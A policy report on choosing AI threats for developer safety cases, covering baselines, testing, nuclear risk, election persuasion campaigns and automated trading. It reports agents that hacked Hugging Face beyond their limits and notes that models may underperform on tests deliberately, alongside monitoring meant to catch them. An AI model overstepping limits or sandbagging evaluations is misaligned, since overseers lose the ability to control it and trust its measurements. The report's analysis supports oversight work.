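An official could put conventional attack planning on the watch list and ask the police to report any sign that AI is making attacks more frequent, or that lone attackers are carrying out attacks that used to take a group. Developers should still train their models to refuse to help with such planning, as they should for many crimes that are too small for a national security case.

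### How a moving baseline hides risk

To judge how much a model adds, testers must compare it with a baseline. That could be the tools people had before capable AI models were widely available, or the best models already on the market.

OpenAI uses the first kind of baseline for biological and chemical weapons. It asks whether a model gives novices meaningful help compared with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

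The second kind of baseline changes each time a company releases a model. The table illustrates a possible effect, using invented figures for the share of novices who complete a simulated attack. Suppose a rule requires safeguards for any model that raises this share by at least 5 percentage points.

| Tools available to novices | Share who succeed | Increase over the previous model | Increase over 2021 tools |
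|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 tools | 2% | – | – |
| Model A | 6% | 4 points | 4 points |
| Model B | 10% | 4 points | 8 points |
| Model C | 14% | 4 points | 12 points |
| Model D | 18% | 4 points | 16 points |
| Model E | 22% | 4 points | 20 points |

With the moving baseline, no model needs safeguards, even though novices using Model E succeed 11 times as often as novices did in 2021. With the fixed baseline, every model from B onwards needs them. If five different companies had made these models, each could use the moving baseline and truthfully report that its own model had changed little.

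Meta's 2025 criteria were vulnerable to this problem. Their baseline was "existing tools and resources", which, read literally, includes AI models that other companies have already released. Meta's most serious risk level also applied only if a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and a model can't do that if a rival's model is just as capable. The 2026 version removes general-purpose AI from the baseline. The test for its "high" risk level is whether the model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

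Although OpenAI uses a fixed baseline for biology, it may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

Critics objected to this clause when OpenAI published it, Fortune (2025) reported. Stelling and colleagues warn more generally that standards could weaken across the industry if companies measure risk relative to their competitors. OpenAI's conditions provide some protection, but a company can easily be more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet once one dangerous model is available, because a second may add little risk.

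Assessors still have good reason to consider which models are already available. If the gang can download a model that will help it attack the water company, blocking the same help in another model will hardly protect anyone. A baseline fixed in 2021 also becomes less realistic every year. Attackers have since acquired better tools unrelated to frontier AI, and an assessor who compares against 2021 could mistake the effects of those tools for the effects of a new model.

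Meta's current wording deals with this second problem by comparing the model with today's tools, excluding general-purpose AI. The baseline still seems to include specialised AI, such as protein-design software, so officials would have to decide whether they want that. Testers may also struggle to keep AI away from the comparison group, now that ordinary search engines provide AI-written answers.

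The two baselines suit different decisions. Officials deciding whether a threat belongs on the list should compare today's tools with and without AI, because the list should reflect what AI as a whole has added. A developer deciding how strict the safeguards on one model should be can also consider what other models already offer. If officials compared against other models when making the list, a threat could drop off it just after somebody released a dangerous model. Under Ortega's scheme, developers might then no longer have to report incidents involving that threat.

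### Whether the developer can measure the capability

A safety case is most useful when testers can measure a dangerous capability before release. For example, SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, about three weeks before its release, and tested versions with different safeguards switched on (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026).

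The testers found no large increase in biological capability over earlier models, but they found that an early version, with the filters around the model switched off, rarely refused one type of harmful request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every such request in the test. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout, so the weakness was in one layer of protection. The testers delivered their final report four days before the release.

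Even a good test can underestimate a model's abilities. Attackers may later find better ways to draw them out, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately. In that case, OpenAI proposes either finding a testing method that overcomes this or assuming a conservative upper bound.

### Whether safeguards would block the harm

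Measuring a capability achieves little if the developer can't do anything about it. OpenAI describes three claims a developer could make about malicious users: that the model refuses to help them, that monitoring catches them before they do too much harm, or that only trustworthy people have access. All three are possible for the water attack, because a request to adapt malware to a water company's pumps is fairly easy to recognise, and the developer could restrict its most capable cyber model to customers it has checked.

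Fraud is harder to block. A scammer who wants a friendly message to a stranger makes much the same request as a lonely person looking for company. The safeguard fails if the model helps both, but refusing both would make the model much less useful. The developer might still notice one account sending thousands of similar messages. Officials should therefore ask, for each scenario, whether the harmful use looks different from ordinary use, either in a single request or across many.

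For loss of control, the developer needs safeguards against the model itself. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI introduced monitoring meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that the monitoring requires about 20 percent more computing power. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible for the breach because it had underestimated what the model could do.

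This suggests that safeguards can at least partly address loss of control, though they are expensive and a developer may fail to use them. A response that takes half an hour may be quick enough to stop an agent that needs days to break into a company, but it is too slow to prevent a harm that is over in minutes.

### Whether somebody else has better tools

Another regulator may be able to reduce the threat more than the developer can. A water regulator, for example, could require companies to keep enough staff to run their pumps by hand. This would protect customers whether or not an attacker used AI.

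That is not enough to take the water attack off the list, because the regulator can limit the damage from an attack, and the developer can also make a successful attack less likely. Officials should estimate how much risk would remain once the other regulator had done everything it reasonably could. For conventional attacks, the police and controls on guns and explosives already provide most of the protection, so a safety case might add little.

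Companies also leave some threats to other processes. Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms don't meet its framework's criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them, and it handles these through other safety procedures. An official who accepts the same arrangement should ask to see those procedures.

### Whether other models are freely downloadable

Safeguards on one model may only send attackers to another. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has already reported attackers using cheap open models, which anyone can download.

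Restricting the best models can still delay attackers. Suppose that in eight months, downloadable models will be able to help the gang attack the water company. Safeguards on today's leading models would then deny the gang this help for only a third of a two-year period. The delay is very useful if water companies use those eight months to fix their systems, but of little use otherwise.

A developer and a government can answer this question differently. Each of five developers could truthfully argue that restricting its own model is pointless while the other four models are available, even if restricting all five would work. A government's list normally applies to many developers, so officials should ask what the list would achieve if all of them complied. They also have to allow for foreign developers outside the government's reach.

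A developer that publishes its model's weights loses most of its safeguards, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing and run it where nobody is monitoring them. Such a developer would probably have to argue that the model is not capable of causing the harm.

### Nuclear weapons: severe but hard to test

A nuclear explosion in a city could kill hundreds of thousands of people, which easily meets any threshold for severity. No terrorist group has ever built a nuclear weapon, so the threat would also be new if a model enabled one to do so. Yet OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to its Research Categories in 2025.

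OpenAI's main reason was secrecy. Basic information about nuclear weapons is public, but governments classify much of the expertise needed to build a working weapon. Testers without access to this knowledge can't write the most important questions or reliably mark the answers. They might accept a convincing wrong answer or fail to recognise a correct one. OpenAI concluded that it could not fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and repeated this in May 2026.

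Even with perfect instructions, a group would also need specialised equipment and fissile material (uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), which are hard to obtain. An AI company can't guard that material the way governments can. The scenario would be different for a state that already has the material, because it might mainly lack knowledge.

OpenAI trains its models to refuse high-risk requests about building weapons and tests whether they do. It also plans to consult the American government about how to assess the risk. Refusal tests are useful because testers don't need to know the right answer to check that a model declined to give it. But these tests don't show how much the model would help someone who got past the refusals.

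A government can do more than a company here. Officials with security clearance could test the model in a classified facility and tell the developer only whether it had passed. The developer would then have to cite a result that neither it nor any reviewer without clearance could examine. This would weaken the safety case, but it is better than having no evidence about so severe a threat. Nuclear weapons are therefore a poor candidate if developers have to do all the testing, but a much better one if the government is willing to share the work.

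### Does "measurable" favour threats that are easy to test?

A rule that threats must be measurable can direct attention to the threats that are easiest to measure. Cyberattacks are easier to measure because computer security specialists were already using capture-the-flag exercises, which have a clear result, before frontier AI existed. There is no equally simple test of whether a model would undermine its developer's control over several months.

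OpenAI's experience gives this objection some support. In 2025, it put long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards in its Research Categories, and said the threat models for autonomy were not yet mature enough for full tracking. Cyberattacks were already a Tracked Category, so the tracked list partly covered the Hugging Face breach the following year, but the breach also involved agents going beyond their limits without anyone telling them to.

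The rule can also leave developers with little reason to pay for tests, because they do not have to address a threat until somebody has built a test for it. A threat could then stay off the list for years because nobody had tried to measure it.

The usual reply is that a threat nobody can yet test should go on a watch list, with funding for research into how to test it. If it went into the safety case now, developers might fill that part with vague assurances because they had no good evidence. OpenAI promises something like a watch list for its Research Categories. It says it will develop the threat models, work on ways to measure the capabilities, carry out periodic reviews and publish summaries where feasible. Its framework gives no budget or deadline for any category.

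An official should set a deadline for the research and name someone responsible for it. For nuclear weapons, a government could pay a laboratory with the necessary clearance to produce a working test within 12 months, and put one named person in charge. If the laboratory missed the deadline, ministers would have to decide publicly whether to extend the research or put the threat on the list anyway.

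Some threats are too urgent to wait for research. Developers can still address them by assuming the worst about the model's capability and concentrating on safeguards. OpenAI already does this in some cases, treating a model as having crossed a danger threshold when the company cannot rule that out. Officials can ask for the same approach if they treat measurability as a reason to include a threat but not as a strict requirement.

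## Deciding on large-scale persuasion campaigns

Governments disagree more clearly about large-scale persuasion than about any other threat. Researchers have good evidence that AI can change people's minds in experiments, but very little that it has changed the result of an election.

### The scenario

A foreign state wants a friendlier government in a country where 30 million people vote. In the six months before a close election, the state's intelligence service uses an AI model to run 20,000 false accounts on social media and messaging apps. It uses the accounts to pose as local residents, post about the election and talk privately with voters. In the worst plausible case, the operation changes who wins, and nobody discovers it until the new government has taken office.

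The same service could use its accounts to spread rumours after a murder, hoping to start riots between two religious groups. Or it could aim a dozen carefully built personas at the advisers of one minister. Each needs its own scenario. Riots could kill people within days, so the developer would have to detect the operation much faster. To study the second case, testers would need to examine long relationships with a few people rather than brief contacts with many.

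All three versions depend on persuasive power, reach and deception, which people often confuse. Persuasive power is how much a message changes the minds of people who pay attention to it. Reach is how many people pay attention. Deception covers whatever the operation hides or falsifies, such as who is speaking, who is paying them or the facts they cite.

A rough calculation shows why the distinction matters. Suppose the friendlier party would otherwise lose by 300,000 votes, or one percentage point. The operation then has to persuade just over 150,000 people to switch sides. If one in 50 people who have a long conversation with a false account switches, that takes 7.5 million conversations, or about two a day for each account, which a model could easily manage. But if only one in 100 people who receive a message stays for a long conversation, each account has to approach about 200 strangers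 a day, and the platforms would probably notice.

Both rates are guesses, and the size of the task also depends heavily on the election. If the party would otherwise lose by only 10,000 votes, each account would have to approach about seven people a day.

### How persuasive AI is in experiments

The largest set of experiments is in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*. British adults rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers compared their answers with those of people who had no such conversation.

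In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature* that December, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had voters talk to a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish election. These conversations lasted three to five rounds. The researchers also ran a fourth experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs.

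*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has since compared models with skilled people. The researchers, from Oxford and Britain's AI Security Institute, recruited ordinary people, the best performers from a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They offered the top performers prizes of up to £1,000.

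| Experiments | Participants | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 76,977 British adults, who discussed 707 issues with 19 models | About 9 to 12 points out of 100 for leading models | 36% to 42% of one model's effect remained after a month |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | About 2,300 Americans, 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles | Among voters who favoured the other candidate, up to about 4 points in the US and about 10 in Canada and Poland | About a third remained after more than a month |
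| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 6,923 people, who discussed British policies or a charity | On policies, about 13 points for AI, 8 for elite debaters and 7 for canvassers | After 5 to 10 months, 1.9 points for AI and no detectable effect for people |

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. In the 2025 British experiments, models told to provide facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. This is evidence against the common fear that AI will sway voters by profiling each of them, at least within a single conversation.

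The contest with debaters supports the same explanation. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the models wrote nearly 300 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, its advantage disappeared against debaters who had spent eight hours training against the AI that had beaten them.

False claims worked about as well as true ones. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between how many of a partner's claims were false and participants' suspicion that it had lied. In the 2025 experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. David Rand, who worked on both 2025 papers, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that "it's not like lies are more compelling than truth." A model pushed to keep producing facts may run out of accurate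 ones. Whatever the reason, an intelligence service would lose little persuasive power by letting its model make false claims.

### Persuasion and manipulation

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), distinguishes manipulation from persuasion in general. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting fear or misrepresenting facts. Rational persuasion instead offers reasons and evidence that the person can examine.

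Researchers ran nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a choice with Gemini 3 Pro or read cards that favoured one side. The choices concerned public policy, investments and health supplements. Two versions of the model had the same hidden goal. The researchers told one to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency. They gave the other no instruction to manipulate and told it not to deceive anyone.

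In the policy discussions, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's. The two versions changed people's policy views about equally well, and both did better than the cards. The tactics made more difference in the other subjects. In the investment task, for example, the first version was better than the second at strengthening opinions people already held.

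An official would need to ask how often a model uses manipulative tactics and how much it changes people's opinions, because the two can diverge. Counting tactics alone could make a clumsy manipulator look more dangerous than a skilful one, and an honest adviser could look as dangerous as a propagandist if the official measured only changed opinions. The official would also need tests on their own population, because the Indian results differed from the British and American ones on most measures.

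### Why voters may not respond as participants did

The participants had agreed to take part and expected to be there for a while, whereas a voter can immediately delete a message from a stranger. A typical conversation in the 2026 experiments lasted 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that exchanges this long are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. They add that across digital content, the number of people who see a message tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is.

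An operation can sometimes persuade people without a conversation. In the 2025 British experiments, a 200-word message from a model shifted people's views by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as a conversation did. Getting voters to read 200 words is easier than getting them to talk for 15 minutes, though it still requires their attention.

The participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). This could distort the results in either direction. Some people resist when they know somebody wants to change their mind, while others may have listened politely because the researchers had asked them to. Earlier research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests that telling people an AI wrote a message doesn't make it less persuasive.

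Strong opinions may be harder to change. Most people have thought little about any particular policy, whereas American voters in 2024 had been hearing about Donald Trump for nine years. This may be why the American effects were much smaller than the Canadian and Polish ones. Even so, Lin and colleagues found larger effects than researchers typically observe from video advertisements.

A real campaign also has opponents. The participants heard only one side, but a voter who talks to a false account may later hear the opposite argument from a colleague. The effects faded over several months, but an operation could save most of its conversations for the last week before polling day, leaving the effects little time to fade.

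The experiments could also underestimate the danger. The participants were talking to strangers, and messages can be more persuasive when they come from someone the recipient knows. A fake account that spent four months discussing football with a voter before mentioning the election might be more persuasive than any model in these studies. Testing this would mean deceiving volunteers for months, so few ethics committees would allow it.

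Another uncertainty is how far AI can persuade people to act. In the charity experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave each participant a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with a neutral chat, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. AI can therefore change behaviour as well as opinions, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller step than voting for a different party. When the researchers gave participants another chance to donate four and a half months later, they detected neither effect.

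### What influence operations have achieved

Investigators have caught several governments using AI for influence operations. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write news stories under their names. The operatives tried to place almost 100 of these stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Darren Linvill, a researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), said the copy seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

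The Iranians used AI mainly to deceive editors, by inventing reporters and writing convincing articles. The editors then published the articles to their own readers. OpenAI detected and stopped the operation, but the number of published articles doesn't show how many readers changed their minds.

*Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reports that adversaries of the United States had used ChatGPT and Claude to plan large propaganda campaigns. Officials feared they would use the same tactics on the midterm elections of 3 November, though in mid-October it was not clear that they were doing so. Senator Mark Warner said that such tools could help foreign actors identify audiences and make their interference more effective. Officials and researchers also worried that rivals might try to influence what chatbots tell people who ask about politics. Such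 an operation would both target the model and spread through it, and the developer would need different safeguards.

A suspected operation can force a country to repeat an election even when its effect on the vote is unknown, as happened in Romania. In December 2024, the country's Constitutional Court annulled a presidential election after intelligence services described a coordinated TikTok campaign for the candidate who had won the first round. The declassified documents did not establish how many votes the campaign had changed, or that it had depended on AI.

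### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements in 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026) in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. The increase looks so large partly because the 2024 figure was less than $63,000. In the weeks before the election, Ridout and Franz (2026) found in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* that many of the advertisements did not disclose their use of AI.

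The advertisements do not seem to have had much effect. Republican groups were behind 90 percent of them, and Republicans lost heavily. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, notes that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence about the advertisements, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. It is even weaker evidence about the covert scenario, because people chatting with a false neighbour, unlike viewers of a political advertisement, do not know that somebody wants their vote.

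Bode and Groome wrote after the midterms, in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (2026), that fundamental questions remained about how effective AI is in elections. The midterms count against claims that cheap AI content would overwhelm voters as soon as campaigns could afford it, but they don't prove that the threat is imaginary.

Campaigns can also do harm without persuading anyone. *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reports experts' concern that voters would doubt real material as well as believe fakes. Chatbots offer voters little help in telling the two apart. The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots in 2026 and found that they consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections. But most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves.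 None of the persuasion experiments measures loss of trust in real material.

### Arguments for putting it on the list

The main argument for addressing large-scale persuasion campaigns is that they can harm self-government. Citizens can remove a bad government at the next election, but only if the election reflects their own choices. A covert operation that changes the result gives power to people the voters did not choose, who may then appoint judges, sign treaties or change the electoral rules.

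Sceptics reply that voters have always been open to persuasion, often by people with selfish motives and poor arguments, and that someone who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot has still made a choice. This is a good reply when the persuasion is open. It fails when a foreign intelligence service poses as a friendly neighbour, because a voter who doesn't know this cannot take the speaker's interests into account.

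Supporters of inclusion also point to falling costs. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their ordinary persuaders £12 an hour, or £2.80 for a typical conversation. A model's side of the same conversation is fewer than 2,000 words, which cost pennies to generate. Low costs could also help legitimate campaigners, such as small charities that cannot afford professional canvassers. Wages may never have been the main obstacle for a large state, which still has to create accounts that survive the platforms' checks and find people willing to listen to them. The drop in cost matters more for a small state or a rich individual who could never have employed thousands of writers.

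Covert operations are also hard to detect, so the number of known cases may be a poor guide to the total. Detection in the United States may be getting worse. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes weakening cooperation between the federal government and its state and industry partners before the midterms.

People could also use this difficulty to justify almost any claim, by saying that evidence is missing because the operation was too well hidden. The Iranian case suggests a better argument, which is that a developer whose model runs on its own computers can see an operation taking shape, perhaps before any platform notices the accounts. A safety case could require the developer to show that it looks for such operations and usually finds them.

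### Arguments against

**Nobody has shown a large effect in a real election.** An official who puts persuasion on the list could be asking developers to spend months on a threat that mostly exists in experiments. But even a small effect can decide a very close race. In 2000, 537 votes in Florida decided the American presidency. An operation could change a national result by shifting a few thousand votes in the right places, but it would have to identify those places in advance, and Florida's margin was exceptional.

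**The main causes lie outside the model.** Social media companies decide how easily false accounts can spread, and voters are more vulnerable if they already distrust their institutions. OpenAI made a similar argument when it said many of the challenges needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level".

Platforms and election authorities can probably do more than a developer about existing accounts, but unlike the developer, they cannot see the operators' instructions to the model.

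**The tests are weak.** Experiments on people are slow, and a developer would have to repeat them for each important model. Ethical rules also limit them to minor harms. For instance, Akbulut and colleagues asked participants to donate to non-profits that did not exist, then revealed the deception. Nobody knows how well these small donations predict how people would vote.

Google DeepMind has nevertheless shown that a developer can run such tests on a leading model. Developers can also supplement them with evidence from after release, such as the number of covert operations they have found and how long each had been running. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that in July 2026 the EU's AI Office discussed using information on real-world use in this way. This evidence comes too late to prevent the first operation, but it can show whether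 the tests predicted what happened after release.

### The danger of governments judging political speech

The free speech objection is that listing persuasion could do harm, while the other arguments concern whether it would achieve much. If developers had to show in a safety case that a model was not too persuasive, the government would be discouraging good arguments along with bad ones. Ministers could describe the opposition's most effective message as manipulation. Cautious developers might refuse to help anyone with politics, which would hurt volunteers and small parties more than wealthy parties that can hire professionals.

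Testing for accuracy would not remove this problem. Lin and colleagues found that models arguing for candidates on the political right made more inaccurate claims. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the research, warn that models may spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when they are told to be truthful. A government that penalised inaccurate political arguments would therefore restrict one side more than the other, and even if its reasons were honest, the more restricted side would have little cause to believe that.

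A better approach is to test for covert deception and targeting rather than opinions. Testers could ask a model to run 50 accounts that pose as residents, support a left-wing party and hide who is paying for them, then make the same request for a right-wing party. They could record whether the model agreed, kept the false identities consistent, helped the accounts avoid detection, and targeted lonely or frightened people. The score would not depend on what the accounts said about taxes or immigration. The testers would also report any difference in how much the model helped each party.

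Such tests need limits because many of the practices they look for are legitimate. Novelists invent characters, dissidents use false names to stay out of prison, and political parties direct their messages at particular groups. A developer should look for many false identities, central control and a hidden sponsor in combination. The tests would still miss a foreign state that paid real citizens to express views they sincerely held. Accepting this gap is reasonable because it keeps officials out of political arguments.

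The rule would also need protection from the government that wrote it. For example, an independent body could publish the test requests after each round, including the names of the parties, so anyone could check whether the requests were even-handed. Testers would then have to write new requests for the next round, because developers could train their models to recognise the published ones.

### What governments and companies have decided

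In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangerous capabilities it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. Besides the argument about societal solutions, OpenAI said that the framework covered only risks that met its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion did not fit the criteria. That definition counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage, so a stolen election could fail to meet it even if it badly harmed a democracy.

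OpenAI said it would still address the problem by keeping its ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, studying how persuasive its models were, and continuing to investigate influence operations. The Iranian case shows that it has done at least some of this. But a company can change its usage policies more easily than it can abandon a claim in a safety case, and outsiders have less evidence for judging whether the policies work.

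Google DeepMind made the opposite choice. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to its safety framework, and it published results for Gemini 3 Pro with that model's release. According to Akbulut and colleagues, one reason to measure harms well below a severe level is that small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. OpenAI's threshold leaves less room for this reasoning, because no single conversation would come anywhere near it.

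In July 2026, the UK government added an entry on interference in democratic processes to its risk register. The entry covers much more than persuasion. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it includes attacks on election infrastructure, intimidation of candidates or voters, and leaks of sensitive information stolen by hackers. A safety case could address several of these threats under cyberattacks, leaving false accounts and misleading content for the persuasion scenario.

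The entry supports treating such interference as a national risk, but it doesn't show that AI developers are the right people to deal with it. Defence Online connects the entry with measures that ministers had announced the week before, including tougher checks on company donations and a cap on overseas donations. Both of these concern political funding and place no duty on AI developers.

These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because OpenAI asked whether persuasion could cause a catastrophe of a particular size, while British officials asked whether interference could cause a national emergency.

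### When each criterion favours inclusion

Whether persuasion campaigns are severe enough to include depends on whether ministers consider a changed election result serious enough on its own. If they count only deaths and financial losses, only the riot scenario is likely to qualify.

Likelihood is the hardest criterion for the election scenario to meet, because there is little evidence that false accounts can hold the attention of enough voters. Platforms could help by publishing how many people replied to the accounts they removed, and how long those exchanges lasted. High reply rates, or an electoral system in which a few thousand votes often decide who governs, would strengthen the case for including the scenario. Reaching the targets is much less of an obstacle in an operation against a minister's advisers. But the main experiments tested members of the public, so an official would first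 want evidence that experienced advisers are also susceptible.

The risk that AI adds depends on the actor. Large states ran networks of false accounts long before they had capable models, so AI mainly makes their operations cheaper and more conversational. Under this criterion, the case for inclusion is clearer if intelligence agencies think that a small state, a criminal group or a wealthy individual would attempt an operation that would be impossible without AI.

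Measurability is a reason to include this threat if the list names covert influence operations rather than persuasion in general. Testers can record whether a model will run false identities for a hidden sponsor. If the list includes only "persuasion", a developer can report how well its model argues, but nobody could say what result would be unacceptable.

Tractability depends on which models the operators use. The Iranians used ChatGPT, so OpenAI could find them and cut off their access. But Hackenburg and colleagues took a downloadable model small enough to run on a laptop and added a second model to choose its most persuasive replies. It then persuaded people at least as well as a version of GPT-4o released in August 2024. Tractability therefore favours including persuasion campaigns in the safety case for as long as operators have a reason to prefer models hosted by the developer, such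 as a better ability to manage thousands of accounts. If operators move to downloadable models, platforms and election authorities will have to do most of the work of countering them.

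## Deciding on automated trading and financial instability

Computers have placed most of the orders on large stock exchanges for years. Most of these computers follow fixed rules that people wrote, such as selling a tenth of a holding every hour. Financial firms have now also started using general-purpose AI models to read the news, suggest trades and sometimes make them. Ortega names automated trading as a plausible threat to national security, but this is too broad for an official to judge because it covers at least three scenarios with different causes.

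Correlated selling happens when many firms' AI systems process the same news in similar ways and sell the same assets within minutes. Nobody intends harm, and each system may be doing what its owner wanted. In the worst plausible version, the selling spreads from shares to government bonds, which banks and funds use as collateral for loans, and firms that had been sound become unable to borrow within hours.

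Trading systems could also learn to collude by competing less with one another, or to manipulate prices with misleading orders. Pension funds and other investors would then get slightly worse prices on every trade, perhaps for years.

An engineered panic needs an attacker. For example, a hostile state could use a model to spread convincing false reports that a large bank is failing, and time them for a week when investors are already nervous. If the state also breaks into the bank's computers, the break-in is a cyberattack and belongs with the cyber threats.

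### How a small fall in prices becomes a large one

Correlated selling is most dangerous when the sellers are in debt. Suppose a fund holds assets worth 100, bought with 90 of borrowed money and 10 of its own capital, and its lenders let it hold assets worth up to ten times its capital. If prices fall by 2 percent, the assets are worth 98. The fund still owes 90, so its capital has dropped from 10 to 8 and it can hold only 80. The 2 percent fall has forced it to sell 18, almost a fifth of its assets.

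The fund's sales push prices down further. The table follows the fund through a second round, assuming that selling 18 lowers prices by another 1 percent.

| Event | Assets | Debts | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Prices fall 2% | 98 | 90 | 8 |
| The fund sells 18 and repays debt | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| Prices fall another 1% | 79.2 | 72 | 7.2 |
| The fund sells 7.2 and repays debt | 72 | 64.8 | 7.2 |

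Here the second sale is much smaller than the first, so the fall soon dies out. In a market with fewer buyers, selling 18 might lower prices by 2.5 percent. The fund would then lose another 2 of its capital and have to sell another 18. The selling could continue until the fund had nothing left or somebody with spare money decided prices were low enough to buy.

Heavy borrowing and similar trading strategies can contribute to financial instability without AI. According to the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026), hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily to follow similar strategies. Market participants told the Bank that funds cutting their debts had contributed to a rise in French bond yields, though the effects on other markets were limited.

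AI could lead more funds to make the same decision at the same time. If 20 funds like the one in the table sell on 20 different days, buyers have to find 18 a day, but if they all sell within the same ten minutes, buyers have to find 360 in that time.

The fall in AI companies' shares in autumn 2026 is not an example of this. The Bank links that period's volatility partly to repeated swings in how much investors expected AI companies to earn, which can happen without any AI system placing a trade.

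### The flash crash and Knight Capital

On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The country's two market regulators traced the crash to nervous investors and one very large sale. At 2.32 pm, a mutual fund company began selling about $4.1 billion of stock index futures, which are contracts whose value follows the overall level of share prices. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of recent trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster.

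The futures fell by more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then stopped trading in them for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price began to climb. The Dow Jones index of large companies was about 9 percent below the previous day's close at its lowest, and finished the day 3.2 percent down.

Many trading firms had switched off their systems, so a few shares traded for a cent and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades that were at least 60 percent above or below the shares' prices moments before.

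Within weeks, American exchanges began pausing trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10 percent in five minutes. In 2013, they replaced these pauses with bands that prevent trades at prices too far from the recent average. They also lowered the thresholds for stopping the whole market. A 7 percent fall in the S&P 500 index now normally halts all share trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 percent fall ends trading for the day. The 7 percent rule halted trading on four days in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread.

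An incomplete software update nearly destroyed Knight Capital, one of the largest firms trading American shares, on 1 August 2012. Its staff had installed the new software on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a program Knight had stopped using years earlier, and that day's orders activated it. The old program no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost over $460 million.

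The exchange cancelled trades in only six of the 154 affected stocks. Most prices soon returned to normal, but Knight needed a $400 million rescue within a week and merged with a rival the following year. American rules already required brokers to set automatic limits on the orders they sent, and regulators fined Knight $12 million for breaking those rules. In 2014, regulators also tightened testing requirements for the computer systems of exchanges and other central parts of the market.

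Knight's loss came from one firm's mistake, and the market survived it. The flash crash is a closer precedent for correlated selling because programs at many firms made a fall worse without any of them malfunctioning. But prices recovered quickly because nothing had happened to the companies themselves, and a fall that began with real bad news could last. The new safeguards mostly protect shares. Most government bonds and currencies trade away from exchanges, where no equivalent halt can stop the whole market.

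### Do language models copy the crowd?

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, repeated an experiment that other researchers had run on 32 financial professionals and published in 2009. Participants trade one after another. Each gets a private clue about whether an asset is worth a lot or a little and can see what earlier participants did. Someone who ignores the clue and copies the earlier trades is herding. If enough people herd, the price stops reflecting what anybody knows.

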